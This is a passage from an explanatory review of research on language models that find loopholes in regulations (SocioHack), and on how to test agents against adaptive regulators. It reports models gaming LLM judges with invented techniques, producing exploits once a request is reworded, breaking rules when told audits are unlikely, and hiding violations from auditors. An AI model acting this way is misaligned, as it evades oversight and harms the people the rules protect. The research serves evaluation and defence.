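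The match is interesting, but it is weak evidence that a model can predict how a law will develop. The timeline has only three stages, and a random order would reproduce it one time in six. Both models are also much more recent than the 2003 law and the 2013 decision, and their training data very probably included both, along with arguments for the later bills. Since Gemini wrote the patches, the sequence may owe as much to its training data on drug law as to Qwen's search. Liu and colleagues describe the agreement as a tendency and not a guarantee.

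The kind of exploit also matters. *Threshold evasion*, such as staying just below a reporting limit, made up about half of the labels that a language model gave to the trained model's historical plans, compared with about a third for one-pass sampling. Numerical limits are easy for a simulation to score, which gives training a clear signal. They also lead to narrow patches, because moving the limit from 100 to 80 stops a plan that uses 99 but still allows one that uses 79.

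Liu and colleagues pooled the plans from the different methods to see which exploits are hard to close. In each of five rounds, they closed the most common remaining loophole and had Gemini judge which plans still worked. The trained model's plans lasted much longer than those from evolutionary search, although closing a loophole from either source took a similar number of separate patches on average. No model revised its plans between rounds, so the test measures how well fixed plans withstand patches, not how well models adapt to them.

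### Penalties, training changes and self-criticism

Besides patching, Liu and colleagues tested changes to the penalties as a defence. They multiplied the penalties in each scoring scheme by values from 0 to 20 and left the gains alone. In a social-media environment, for instance, the penalty for a suspended account is normally 100 points, and at the highest setting it would be 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had only a limited effect on recall. Even at 20 times the normal level, the model found most of the historical loopholes.

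The design makes this result less surprising. A plan that stays within the rules may never be penalized, however large the penalty. The reward also depends on ranks and on whether a plan beats the earlier best, so a larger penalty has no effect unless it changes one of these. A loophole counts toward recall if even one plan uses it, so recall would be the same if higher penalties had cut the use of an exploit from 30 plans to one. The inspection game also predicts that higher fines can fail, but because the regulator inspects less. Here, Gemini checks every plan regardless of the penalty.

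Liu and colleagues then changed the training procedure itself in three environments, where the ordinary version had an average recall of 0.70. The best of 13 settings reduced this to 0.57:

| Change to training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Less random choice of words (three settings) | 0.57–0.70 |
| More random choice of words | 0.80 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model (five settings) | 0.67–0.73 |
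| Bonus for varied output (three settings) | 0.63–0.73 |
| Resetting the trained parameters every three rounds | 0.67 |

If each environment has ten known loopholes, the drop from 0.70 to 0.57 is four loopholes out of 30, and the lowest of 13 results would probably be somewhat below 0.70 by chance alone. Only changes in the randomness of the model's output had a consistent effect, with recall rising or staying level at each increase. Less random output probably produces fewer different plans, and so finds fewer loopholes, without making the model less likely to use the ones it finds.

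Keeping the model close to its original version made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that the original model already proposed most of the exploits, so staying close to it would not remove them.

Asking the model to criticise its own work did not catch most exploits either. On average, Qwen flagged as exploitative 37% of the loopholes found through training. It was more reliable when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, and tended to miss exploits that relied on unclear procedures or on how several institutions' rules interact. To judge how useful self-criticism is, a developer would also need to know how many harmless plans the model flags.

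These are narrow tests of a few defences. Liu and colleagues did not try human review, formal checks of the rules or monitoring after deployment, and they say their results do not rule out an effective defence.

### How far to trust the scores

Almost every number above depends on Gemini's judgement of whether a plan matches an amendment. Liu and colleagues report two human checks of this judgement, with rather different results. In one, two people labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini's labels matched the final labels on 93 pairs. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.86.

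The other check used annotators with legal backgrounds and kept the 83 pairs on which two of them agreed. Gemini gave the same answer on 78% of these (kappa 0.55). Of the 36 pairs that Gemini called matches, the annotators rejected 12. In one of these, the amendment banned pre-ticked consent boxes and the plan was to remove them, but Gemini counted this compliant plan as an exploit. Errors of this kind inflate precision. They should affect recall less because, according to Liu and colleagues, such plans usually appear after an earlier plan has exploited the same loophole.

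A broad plan can also match many amendments, as the airline plan did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give such plans too much credit. If training teaches the model to include more tactics in each plan, recall will rise even if no single tactic is better developed.

Another worry is that a plan can earn points in the simulator by sounding effective, because Gemini has to turn a page of free text into a list of actions and results. One plan from evolutionary search proposed to avoid airline checks with "micro-entropy pulses" and "biometric mimicry", neither of which is a real industry technique. Plans with such inventions did well enough in the simulation to survive and multiply. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites even cruder failures, in which language-model judges accepted a single opening bracket as a correct answer. So a model trained on Gemini's scores might learn to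 exploit Gemini as well as the regulations. Liu and colleagues also compared the simulator with human annotators, but good agreement on a sample of plans doesn't rule out errors on the unusual plans that training favours.

Gemini rated the trained model's plans as more feasible than those from evolutionary search, at 2.8 out of 4 against 1.9 on the historical rules. Plans from prompting with patches also scored 2.8, so training made the plans broader but not noticeably more feasible.

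Qwen may also have remembered some of the historical loopholes instead of working them out from the rules. Travel websites, for example, have explained hidden-city ticketing for years. The synthetic and fictional results show that the model can find loopholes nobody has written about, although people had made sure those loopholes were discoverable. They don't show how much of the 61% on historical rules came from memory.

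The missing control is a fictional version of the historical rules. *SocietyBench* (2026) does something similar for forecasting by disguising real events so that a model can't simply recall what happened next, though it lists stronger disguises among its next steps. Another approach is to plant newly invented flaws in real law, which a model can't have read about. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), lawyers made small changes to existing legislation that looked reasonable but broke an important provision, such as a narrower definition that removed many of the law's obligations. Each puzzle took three to ten hours of expert time, which makes a large set expensive.

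The results also cover a limited range of models and tasks. Four other open models, some with only about 4 billion active parameters, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training, so the behaviour is probably not peculiar to Qwen3-30B. But without one-pass samples from those models, it's unclear how much the training contributed. Liu and colleagues didn't test any closed frontier models, and stronger models may well find more loopholes.

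The model also wrote each plan as a single text. It never filed a form, waited for a reply or changed course halfway through, as a company does when a regulator objects. SocioHack tests whether a model can propose an exploit, and carrying one out could be much harder.

### Is it only a test of ability?

Clark, who works at Anthropic, called the results "totally unsurprising" and described the tasks as "basically capability evals" with some grey morality on top. Much of this criticism is fair, because the instructions reward a high score and do not ask the model to respect the purpose of the rules. A model that finds loopholes is doing roughly what the task requires.

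The refusals are harder to attribute to ability. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen for a plan that would game the rules, it often refused. When they asked it to score well under the same rules, it almost never refused and produced such plans anyway. The same pattern appeared with one-pass sampling, so the cause is the wording of the request and not the training. A developer who tested only the direct request would think the model safer than it is.

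Clark still thinks the work matters, and expects automated exploitation to become a kind of "institutional DDoS". A DDoS attack disables a website by flooding it with requests. The comparison suggests that an agency able to handle ten clever schemes a year might fail if it received ten thousand less clever ones. SocioHack can't test this, because Gemini has time to patch after every round. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of SocioHack, although Liu and colleagues have released code that would make one easier.

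### Testing draft laws

Liu and colleagues suggest running the same search on a regulation before it takes effect, so that drafters can close the loopholes it finds. They also grouped 781 summaries of the trained model's strategies into 167 patterns, 23 of which appeared in unrelated areas of regulation. From these they propose a checklist for drafters that includes fragile thresholds, definitions that are easy to exploit, limits per person or company, procedural delays, and clauses that contradict one another.

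*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) makes a similar proposal with a different method. It translates tax rules into a formal language so that a program can simulate transactions and search for ones that reduce tax in unintended ways. The method exposed a loophole in a complex worked example, and the paper argues that with enough computing power, governments or outside groups could test every new law in public. The main obstacle was translation, because even the larger language models tested did not translate the rules well enough. The formal approach has an advantage over SocioHack because the program applies explicit rules to each plan, so a plan can't pass just by sounding effective. But if the translation is wrong, the loopholes it finds may not exist in the actual law.

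Precision is likely to be lower on a draft than on the historical rules, where 91% of the trained model's plans matched a known amendment. A draft has no known amendments to compare against, so a lawyer must check each suggestion. In SocioHack's historical set, 29 of the trained model's plans matched no amendment, and two people checked whether they were feasible. Liu and colleagues say most such plans were lawful behaviour that happened to score points, not new loopholes. They describe the output as hypotheses that need expert review.

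An empty result would be harder still to interpret, because the draft might be sound or the search might be poor. Drafters could test the search by planting flaws, as the lawyers did for *Legal Zero-Days*, and counting how many it finds. If it finds eight out of ten, its failure to find anything else is mildly reassuring, but if it finds only two, they have learned very little about the draft.

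## Measuring an agent when the regulator keeps changing

In most of the 100-round runs by Liu and colleagues, the model's best score came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. A score that stops rising is hard to interpret in any contest of this kind. If an agent gets past the regulator 50% of the time in every round, both sides may have stopped changing, or both may have improved at the same pace. They may also be cycling, with the agent returning to old exploits once the regulator stops checking for them.

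Each round scores the agent against a different opponent, so running more rounds will not show whether the agent has improved. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress.

### Two tables with the same diagonal

A tester can save versions of the agent and the regulator during the run, then test every saved agent against every saved regulator. A *cross-play table* records the results. In the two invented tables below, A1 to A4 are successive versions of an agent, and R1 to R4 are the corresponding versions of the regulator they faced during the run. Each entry is the percentage of attempts in which the agent gets an exploit past the regulator.

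Progress on both sides:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **50** | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| A2 | 70 | **50** | 30 | 15 |
| A3 | 85 | 70 | **50** | 30 |
| A4 | 95 | 85 | 70 | **50** |

A cycle:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **50** | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| A2 | 70 | **50** | 30 | 50 |
| A3 | 50 | 70 | **50** | 30 |
| A4 | 30 | 50 | 70 | **50** |

During the run, the tester sees only the diagonal, where every entry is 50 in both tables. If neither side had changed, all the other entries would also be 50.

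In the first table, the newest agent gets past the first regulator 95% of the time (bottom row), compared with 50% for the first agent. The newest regulator lets the first agent through only 5% of the time (last column). The diagonal is flat because both sides have improved a great deal together.

In the second table, the newest agent gets past the first regulator only 30% of the time, less often than the first agent did. The newest regulator lets the first agent through 70% of the time, so it has lost a defence that the first regulator had. Something similar happened when a spam filter dropped old rules to make room for new ones.

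Comparing each version with its immediate predecessor would not have revealed the difference between the two tables. In both, every agent gets past the previous regulator 70% of the time and the next one 30% of the time. The tables differ only for versions at least two steps apart, so a tester who keeps just the last two versions can't detect the cycle.

A program can find cycles in a table by searching for closed loops of victories. In the second table, A2 beats R1, R3 beats A2, A4 beats R3, and R1 beats A4, forming a loop. The first three results also hold in the first table, but A4 beats R1 there, so the results don't form a loop. Noise can produce false loops. With 50 attempts per entry, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a loop that depends on an entry of 45 is not worth reporting.

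The agent and the regulator must both stay frozen while the tester fills in the table. If either is a language model, the tester must restore the parameters and any notes it had at the time, then delete whatever it writes during one pairing before starting the next.

### Where the method comes from

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a version of this comparison in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. They played the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. They called the result a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". This plot covers half of a cross-play table. Nolfi and Floreano later filled in the whole table and called it a master tournament.

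The number of pairings in a full table grows quickly with the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures for 500 generations, so a full table would have required 250,000 pairings. They used only every tenth generation, which reduced the number to 2,500. Sampling this way hides short-lived changes but still shows whether late versions beat early ones.

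Real tables are also messier than the invented ones. Cliff and Miller expected steady progress to appear as smooth shading and cycles as diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork that they called tartan. None had regular bands. They then evolved rock-paper-scissors players and showed that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce a patchwork, so the plot alone does not distinguish them.

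To tell them apart, they recommend recording what the players did. In one of their simulations, one side came to favour rock, the other learned to answer with paper, and the same sequence returned about every 40 generations. For a regulator test, the equivalent record is a dated list of the exploits in use and the checks in force. If the agent repeatedly returns to an exploit shortly after the regulator drops the check for it, drift becomes an unlikely explanation.

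Training against old opponents can reduce cycling. Rosin and Belew's *hall of fame* method (1997) stores the best individual from each generation and draws later opponents from this archive. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to programs written by a language model. The programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified programs until one did well against earlier champions.

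Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever program *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *c* beat *a*. When each new program trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of cycles fell by 77%. This is strong evidence that training against more previous champions helps in this game, but the game has no regulator and no rules to evade. In addition, the language model wrote the programs but did not compete itself.

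An agent that beats its own past opponents may still lose to others. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish *local progress* against current opponents, *historical progress* against earlier ones, and *global progress* against all possible opponents. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which individuals trained with a hall of fame were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but sometimes lost to individuals trained without one. A cross-play table from a single run can show historical progress at most.

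An agent's rank can also depend on how the results in the table are combined. Suppose one agent gets past each of four regulators 55% of the time, while another gets past two of them 95% of the time and the other two 45%. The second has the higher average, 70%, but only the first succeeds more than half the time against all four. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared agents over 1.33 million games of a card game, and ranking by games won put a different agent first than ranking by opponents beaten. A tester concerned with the worst regulator an agent might meet needs the agent's whole row of the table.

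### Exploitability

A cross-play table from the board game Go shows how misleading historical progress can be. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but can be lured into forming a ring of stones that its opponent then captures. The researchers trained KataGo to resist this attack, trained an adversary to beat the new version, and repeated the process for nine rounds. KataGo had the regulator's role, since it had a weakness to patch, and the adversary had the agent's.

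The table looked much like the first invented one. When the program could search at least a modest number of positions per move, each version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries beat earlier versions of the program. But the researchers then trained a new adversary against the final version, without access to the intermediate ones. It won 81% of games at a superhuman search setting by attacking a ring, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

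*Exploitability* measures how much an opponent could gain by playing a best response. In a zero-sum game, let *v*\* be the payoff a player can guarantee with the best possible plan, and let *v*(*π*, *b*(*π*)) be the payoff from plan *π* when the opponent plays the best response *b*(*π*). The plan's exploitability is

*δ*(*π*) = *v*\* − *v*(*π*, *b*(*π*))

In the harbour example, the best patrol plan limits an attacker to an expected gain of 3.75. A boat that spends 70% of its time at the fuel depot and 30% at the ferry terminal lets the attacker gain 4.2 at the terminal, so that plan's exploitability is 0.45. A boat that never leaves the depot lets the attacker gain 6, so the exploitability is 2.25. In games that are not zero-sum, a tester can report how much the best-responding opponent gains above its equilibrium payoff.

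The harbour has three targets, so anyone can check them all. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that finding an exact best response normally requires working through every decision in the game, and one common form of poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decisions. A regulator that reads free text faces more possible plans than anyone could list.

Timbers and colleagues freeze one player and use reinforcement learning and search to train an opponent against it. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, since a true best response gains at least as much. Failing to find a gain doesn't give an upper bound, because the training may have missed the exploit. Against a poker program that always calls, their method found 69% of the gain known to be available, while a simple hand-written search found 99%. Against a program that played at random, their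 method found 99% and the hand-written search found 65%. It is therefore worth trying several methods and reporting the largest gain.

A short search can also miss a weakness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game did badly at first and began to exploit it only after roughly 50 training steps, so a tester who stopped after 30 would have reported no weakness.

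A tester can also report how many attempts or how much computing power an attack needed to achieve its gain, because equally exploitable agents can differ in quality. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are fully exploitable, but they are not equally good. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracked the gain across saved versions of a program that plays liar's poker. A trained opponent won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. This suggests that the program became harder to exploit, provided the opponent was trained equally thoroughly each time.

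Language models can be exploitable even when their average behaviour looks right. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the symmetric version, the equilibrium is to choose each option half the time. When the models reasoned first, their average as the matching player was close to half, but only because Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the options. They chose the first option listed in at least 96% of replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

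To measure exploitability, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, found the opponent's best fixed response to one half, and scored it on the other. This avoids mistaking luck for a pattern. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets six heads, betting on heads wins 60% of those tosses but only about half of the next ten. Even when the models could request random numbers, the opponent earned 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

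### Policy regret

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain from an agent's plan. Regret is the usual measure of how much the agent lost by choosing that plan, and it compares the agent's results with those of the best single action in hindsight. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to what the agent does.

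Let *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the agent's loss in round *t*, which can depend on everything the agent has done so far. Ordinary regret is

Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*)

The second term replaces the agent's action in each round with *y* but leaves its history alone. It therefore describes an impossible situation in which the agent does *y* every time and the regulator goes on reacting to what the agent really did. *Policy regret* replaces the history as well:

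Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*)

Suppose a firm can file honest reports or cut corners. The regulator begins with light supervision. After an honest report it uses light supervision in the next round, and after a bad one it uses strict supervision, which costs the firm more whatever it does:

| Firm's cost per round | Light supervision | Strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
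| Honest report | 2 | 6 |
| Cut corners | 1 | 5 |

A firm that cuts corners for 100 rounds pays 1 in the first round and 5 in each of the other 99, or 496 in total. With the same supervision, honest reports would have cost 2 + 99 × 6 = 596. Cutting corners was the cheaper action in every round, so the firm's ordinary regret is zero. But if the firm had been honest from the start, supervision would have stayed light and it would have paid 200, so its policy regret is 296.

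For a firm that is always honest, ordinary regret is instead higher than policy regret. The firm pays 200, and cutting corners under the same light supervision would have cost it 100, so its ordinary regret is 100. Its policy regret is zero. A tester who ranked the two firms by ordinary regret would prefer the other firm, even though it paid more than twice as much.

The same problem can affect training. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

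Low policy regret is not always achievable. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that penalises the agent in every later round if its first action was the wrong one. No algorithm can identify that action in advance, so none can guarantee low policy regret against every such opponent. If the opponent's response depends only on the last *m* rounds, the agent can learn by repeating each action for more than *m* rounds before judging it. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret then grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so the average per round shrinks as *T* grows. This guarantee does not cover a regulator that never withdraws a patch, because its response can depend on any earlier round.

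To calculate policy regret, a tester has to rerun the regulator from the beginning for each alternative, because the log contains only the regulator's reactions to what the agent did. The tester can do this easily with a simulated regulator, but it is usually impossible with a real one. With free-text plans, the tester also has to choose a few reference policies, such as complying throughout. Low policy regret doesn't prove good conduct, since the patient agent that complied during the regulator's trial and violated every day afterwards would score very well.

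### Counting events around each patch

Some simpler measures describe what happens to the rules and to the people they protect:

| Measure | Formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first exploit after patch *j* | *A*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ | *p*ⱼ is the number of attempts the agent had made when the patch took effect, and *e*ⱼ is the number of the attempt that next succeeded |
| Same-mechanism share | *S* = *m*/*n* | *n* is the number of patches after which the agent had at least *w* attempts, and *m* is the number of those after which it used the same mechanism within *w* attempts |
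| Harm per round | *H* = (1/*T*) × Σ *h*ₜ | *h*ₜ is the harm from all violations in round *t*, and *T* is the number of rounds |
| Burden on compliant conduct | *B*ₜ = (*r*ₜ − *r*₀)/*N* | *N* is the number of honest plans in a fixed set, *r*₀ the number that the original rules reject, and *r*ₜ the number that the rules in round *t* reject |

The first measure needs care when the agent finds no exploit before the next patch or the end of the test. Suppose the agent finds an exploit in 3, 8 and 15 attempts after three patches, and finds none in 40 attempts after two others. Averaging only the successes gives 8.7 attempts. The median over all five patches is 15, which is fairer because it counts the two failed searches. If more than half of the searches fail, the tester can report only that the median is above 40.

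A high same-mechanism share suggests that patches block particular moves but leave the underlying gap open. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, every adversary in the nine rounds attacked a ring of stones, though the rings differed in size and position. A human could defend against all of them in much the same way, but training KataGo against one kind of ring did not help it much against the next.

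This share depends heavily on how broadly the tester defines a mechanism. In Chile, some vendors hid their hake and others claimed that it had been frozen before the ban. A tester could count these as one mechanism, concealment, or as two, hidden goods and false statements. The tester should therefore define the categories before the run, and whoever applies them should not know which version of the test an exploit came from.

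The measure of harm has to include violations the regulator missed, so the tester needs outcome data that neither the agent nor the regulator can see, like the mystery shoppers' reports. A tester who counts only detected violations will record more harm when the regulator gets better at detection. The measure also has to account for severity, because an agent that replaces ten small violations with one serious one commits fewer violations but may do more harm.

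The burden measure detects a regulator that stops violations by forbidding almost everything. Suppose a tester writes 40 honest plans, of which the original rules reject 2 and the final rules reject 14. The burden is then (14 − 2)/40, or 30%. If harm per round fell from 10 to 4 over the same period, whether this is an improvement depends on what the honest plans were worth. The plans should include some near the boundaries of the rules, since even a clumsy patch will usually allow ordinary plans.

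### Four versions of the experiment

These measures describe a run but do not explain it. If violations fall while the regulator is patching, the cause could be the patches, the longer instructions, or the agent's awareness that someone is responding to it. A tester can separate these causes by running the same agent in four conditions, or *arms*:

| Arm | What happens to the rules |
|---|---|
| Frozen | They stay as they were at the start |
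| Unrelated patches | They change on a typical schedule, but the patches close nothing the agent can use |
| Replayed patches | They change according to a record of patches from another agent's run |
| Adaptive | The regulator patches what this agent does |

Suppose the agent breaks the rules in 60% of attempts in the frozen arm, 55% with unrelated patches, 40% with replayed patches and 25% in the adaptive arm. The rate falls by 35 percentage points in total, and each step means something different.

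The 5-point gap between the frozen and unrelated arms is the effect of amending the rules at all. A longer prompt may distract a model, and frequent amendments may make it more cautious. The unrelated patches should match the real ones in length, tone and timing, or this comparison will measure the difference in style.

The 15-point gap between the unrelated and replayed arms is the effect of closing real loopholes, whoever found them. Only some of the patches will block exploits that this agent would have used.

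The last 15 points, between the replayed and adaptive arms, come from the regulator's response to this particular agent. Some of this difference arises because each patch blocks something the agent has just done. The agent may also be holding back, since only in the adaptive arm can it avoid a patch by doing so. The tester can separate these effects by comparing the agent's behaviour in each arm before the first patch, when the rules were still identical. The instructions must describe the regulator the same way in all four arms, because a model that reads "the regulator will respond to you" in only one arm may change its behaviour because of that sentence.

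The choice of donor for the replayed arm affects the result. Patches from a weaker model may miss everything a stronger one would try, which would make the adaptive regulator look more effective than it is. The cleanest donors are other runs of the same agent, and using several limits the effect of any one odd run.

If the agent trains during the experiment, each arm produces a different trained model. The tester can then compare these models on frozen regulators that none of them has encountered. SocioHack lacked the frozen arm needed for this comparison.

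### Giving every agent the same regulators

Comparing two agents is also difficult because in an adaptive test each agent's behaviour determines the rules it faces. Suppose one agent tries crude exploits from the start. The regulator soon closes them all, and the agent ends the test under strict rules with few violations. Another agent uses one subtle exploit that the regulator doesn't notice, so its rules never change and it repeats the same violation throughout. The two agents' violation rates aren't directly comparable, because they were measured under different rules.

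The tester can make agents' results comparable again by saving regulators from many runs and testing every agent against the same frozen set. Some of these regulators should come from runs that involved none of the agents being tested, since each agent has already practiced against the regulators from its own runs. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a similar *cross-test* for evolved robots, in which the best individuals from one set of independent runs are tested against the best opponents from another. SocioHack's survival test also applied the same patches to plans from different methods.

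Kumar and colleagues tested programs against the same 317 human-written Core War opponents. Programs that GPT-4.1 mini evolved to defeat a single human-written program beat or tied, on average, only 28% of human-written programs. Programs from later rounds of the longer contest did better against opponents they had never faced.

The choice of shared regulators can still change the ranking. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a language model for a game between a hider and a seeker, then tested it in new live matches against several opponents. Training improved its play against the familiar opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the model scored +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. A single average over roles and opponents would have hidden these differences.

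Testing agents against the same set of frozen regulators allows a fair comparison of how well they do under the same rules, but it removes the adaptation that the test was meant to study. Live runs are therefore useful too, because they measure how each agent behaves when its own actions change the rules. The tester should hold the update ratio constant in the live runs.

### Why the run is the unit

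The rounds of an adaptive test are not independent observations, because a patch in one round changes what the agent can do in every later round. An agent that happens to find a good exploit early may have high violation rates for the rest of the run.

Suppose a tester does eight runs of 100 rounds, with one attempt per round. The violation rates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, which average 30%. If the 800 rounds were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 33%. But six of the eight runs fall well outside that interval. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard error of 5.2 points and an interval of about 18% to 42%.

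For quantities such as medians, a *bootstrap* can serve the same purpose. The tester draws eight runs at random from the original eight, allowing repeats and keeping all the rounds of each run together. The tester recalculates the quantity for thousands of such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. Foster resampled whole sequences of ten choices, because models that could see their earlier choices tended to alternate between the options, so one choice largely determined the next. With only eight runs, the bootstrap range will probably be somewhat too narrow.

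Some effects can be detected only across many runs. The Core War programs from different starting points came to behave more alike over successive rounds, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues describe this tendency as weak, absent from some runs and detectable only when they combined all 96.

The tester can save effort by starting each arm from the same environments and random seeds, then analysing the differences within each matched set. Twenty runs in one environment still support conclusions only about that environment. For a broader claim about regulation, each environment is one unit of analysis, and the runs within it are repeated measurements.

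With a budget of 1,000 rounds, 20 runs of 50 rounds will usually give a more precise average than 10 runs of 100. But the shorter runs will miss any exploit that the agent would only find after round 50, so it makes sense to let a few runs continue for much longer.

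## What adaptive tests can show about an agent's behaviour

An agent that rarely breaks a rule during a test may be serving the rule's purpose, or it may simply expect an inspector. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any order above $500, so that managers know about large purchases. Its purchasing agent needs twelve chairs at $100 each, and could do at least five things:

- *Follow the rule's purpose*: it asks for approval.
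- *Follow only the wording*: it places three orders of $400, none of which needs approval.
- *Comply when detection is likely*: it asks for approval if it expects an audit, and otherwise just buys the chairs.
- *Probe with small violations*: it orders six chairs without approval to see whether anyone objects.
- *Hide violations*: it places one order for $1,200 and records it as three.

If auditors read the purchase records every week, only the agent that orders six chairs is likely to be caught. A fixed-rule test would pass all four of the others.

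A tester can tell the patterns apart by patching the rule, making checks rarer, and comparing the visible record with a hidden measure. Here the patched rule could count all orders within a week as one. The hidden measure could be the suppliers' delivery notes, which would serve the same purpose as the mystery shoppers in Chile.

| Pattern | When a patch arrives | When checks become rarer | Hidden measure compared with visible one |
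|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the purpose | Little changes, because the agent wasn't using the loophole | No change | Both low |
| Follows only the wording | The old exploit stops, and one that fits the new wording replaces it | No change | Few violations on either, but the hidden measure shows harm |
| Complies when detection is likely | Little changes unless the patch makes detection likelier | Violations rise | They agree on checked actions, but the hidden one is higher on unchecked actions |
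| Probes with small violations | New small violations soon follow | Violations grow step by step | The hidden one picks up the small violations earlier |
| Hides violations | Visible violations fall, but hidden ones do not | Violations continue, with less effort to hide them | The hidden one is higher even on checked actions |

The hidden measure has to record harm as well as violations. Splitting a $1,200 purchase into three $400 orders breaks no rule, so the tester would also have to count large purchases that no manager knew about.

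An adaptive test has to distinguish checked actions from unchecked ones. Suppose two agents each place 200 orders, and auditors check 100 of each agent's orders and find two violations by each. The delivery notes show that each agent actually committed 42. If the first agent committed two on checked orders and 40 on unchecked ones, it was predicting the checks. If the second committed 21 on each kind, it hid 19 violations on orders the auditors checked. When an agent can't predict individual checks, the tester can announce a different inspection rate and see whether violations change.

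An agent that misread the original rule can look like one that follows only the rule's wording. After a patch clarifies the rule, the first agent should no longer misunderstand it, but the second will look for another gap. Agents can also combine patterns, for instance by probing first and hiding their behaviour later.

### Telling a model that audits are unlikely

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how twelve language models respond to what they read about enforcement. Each model played a purchasing chatbot in a simulated company and had to choose a vendor for toner cartridges. Its instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

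When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. With that fine, a violation saves money on average unless detection is certain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%.

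The agent's compliance appears to depend on detection, but the added text also put a price on something the rule had simply prohibited. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because it raised the fine and the chance of an audit together.

Gemini 3 Flash did not choose vendors by calculating costs alone. With a fine of $7,200, a violation loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one third. Yet when the prompt described an audit as likely but certification as optional, the model chose a certified vendor only 18% of the time.

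Most violations were open, with the model's stated reasoning mentioning the broken rule in 96% of more than 6,000 cases. But the models read about audits and never experienced one, so the experiment can't show whether they would learn a real inspection pattern or start hiding violations after a fine.

### Compliance under pressure

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether agents follow required procedures while they complete a task. Language models turned legal and security texts, including the EU's data protection law, into 847 checkable rules. They then wrote 4,128 scenarios in which following a rule makes a task harder, and built simulated databases, servers and file systems for the agents to work in. A log records every action, so the scoring can detect a skipped step, such as a missing consent check, that the final answer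 would not reveal.

The same task can come with different amounts of pressure. A neutral request might ask for a report on a department's salaries, while a high-pressure version comes from the chief executive with an urgent deadline. These are some of the results for twelve models under combined pressure from authority and urgency:

| Model | Tasks completed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
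| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |

Without pressure, GPT-5's compliance was 99.1%. Pressure from authority alone reduced it to 40.2%, and urgency alone to 62.5%. Compliance here is the average share of applicable rules that the agent kept, weighted by severity, not the share of scenarios in which it behaved well. GPT-5 is also well behind current models.

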